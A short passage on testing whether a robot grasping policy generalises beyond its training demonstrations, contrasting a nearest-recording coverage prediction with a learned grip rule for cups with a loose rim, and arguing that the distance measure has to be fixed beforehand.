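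If changing the task adds more distance than changing the band, the closest recordings show plain cups going into the drawer. Suppose these are at distance 1 and the yellow-banded cups in the basket task are at distance 2. With the weighting from Grachev and colleagues' lookup table and $\tau = 1$, the plain cups get 73% of the weight, so the coverage view predicts that the robot will lift the cup by its loose rim. If the policy has learned that a yellow band calls for a different grip, the robot should hold the cup round the body in the drawer task too. Testing cups with a blue band and a sound rim, which the demonstrator lifts by the rim, would show whether the policy was merely treating every banded cup the same way.

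A grip round the body would be a success that the coverage view had failed to predict, provided that its supporters had chosen their distance measure beforehand. Otherwise they could give the yellow band more weight after seeing the result and say that the training data had covered the case. Even a success that the view had failed to predict would not prove that the policy knows why a loose rim is a problem.
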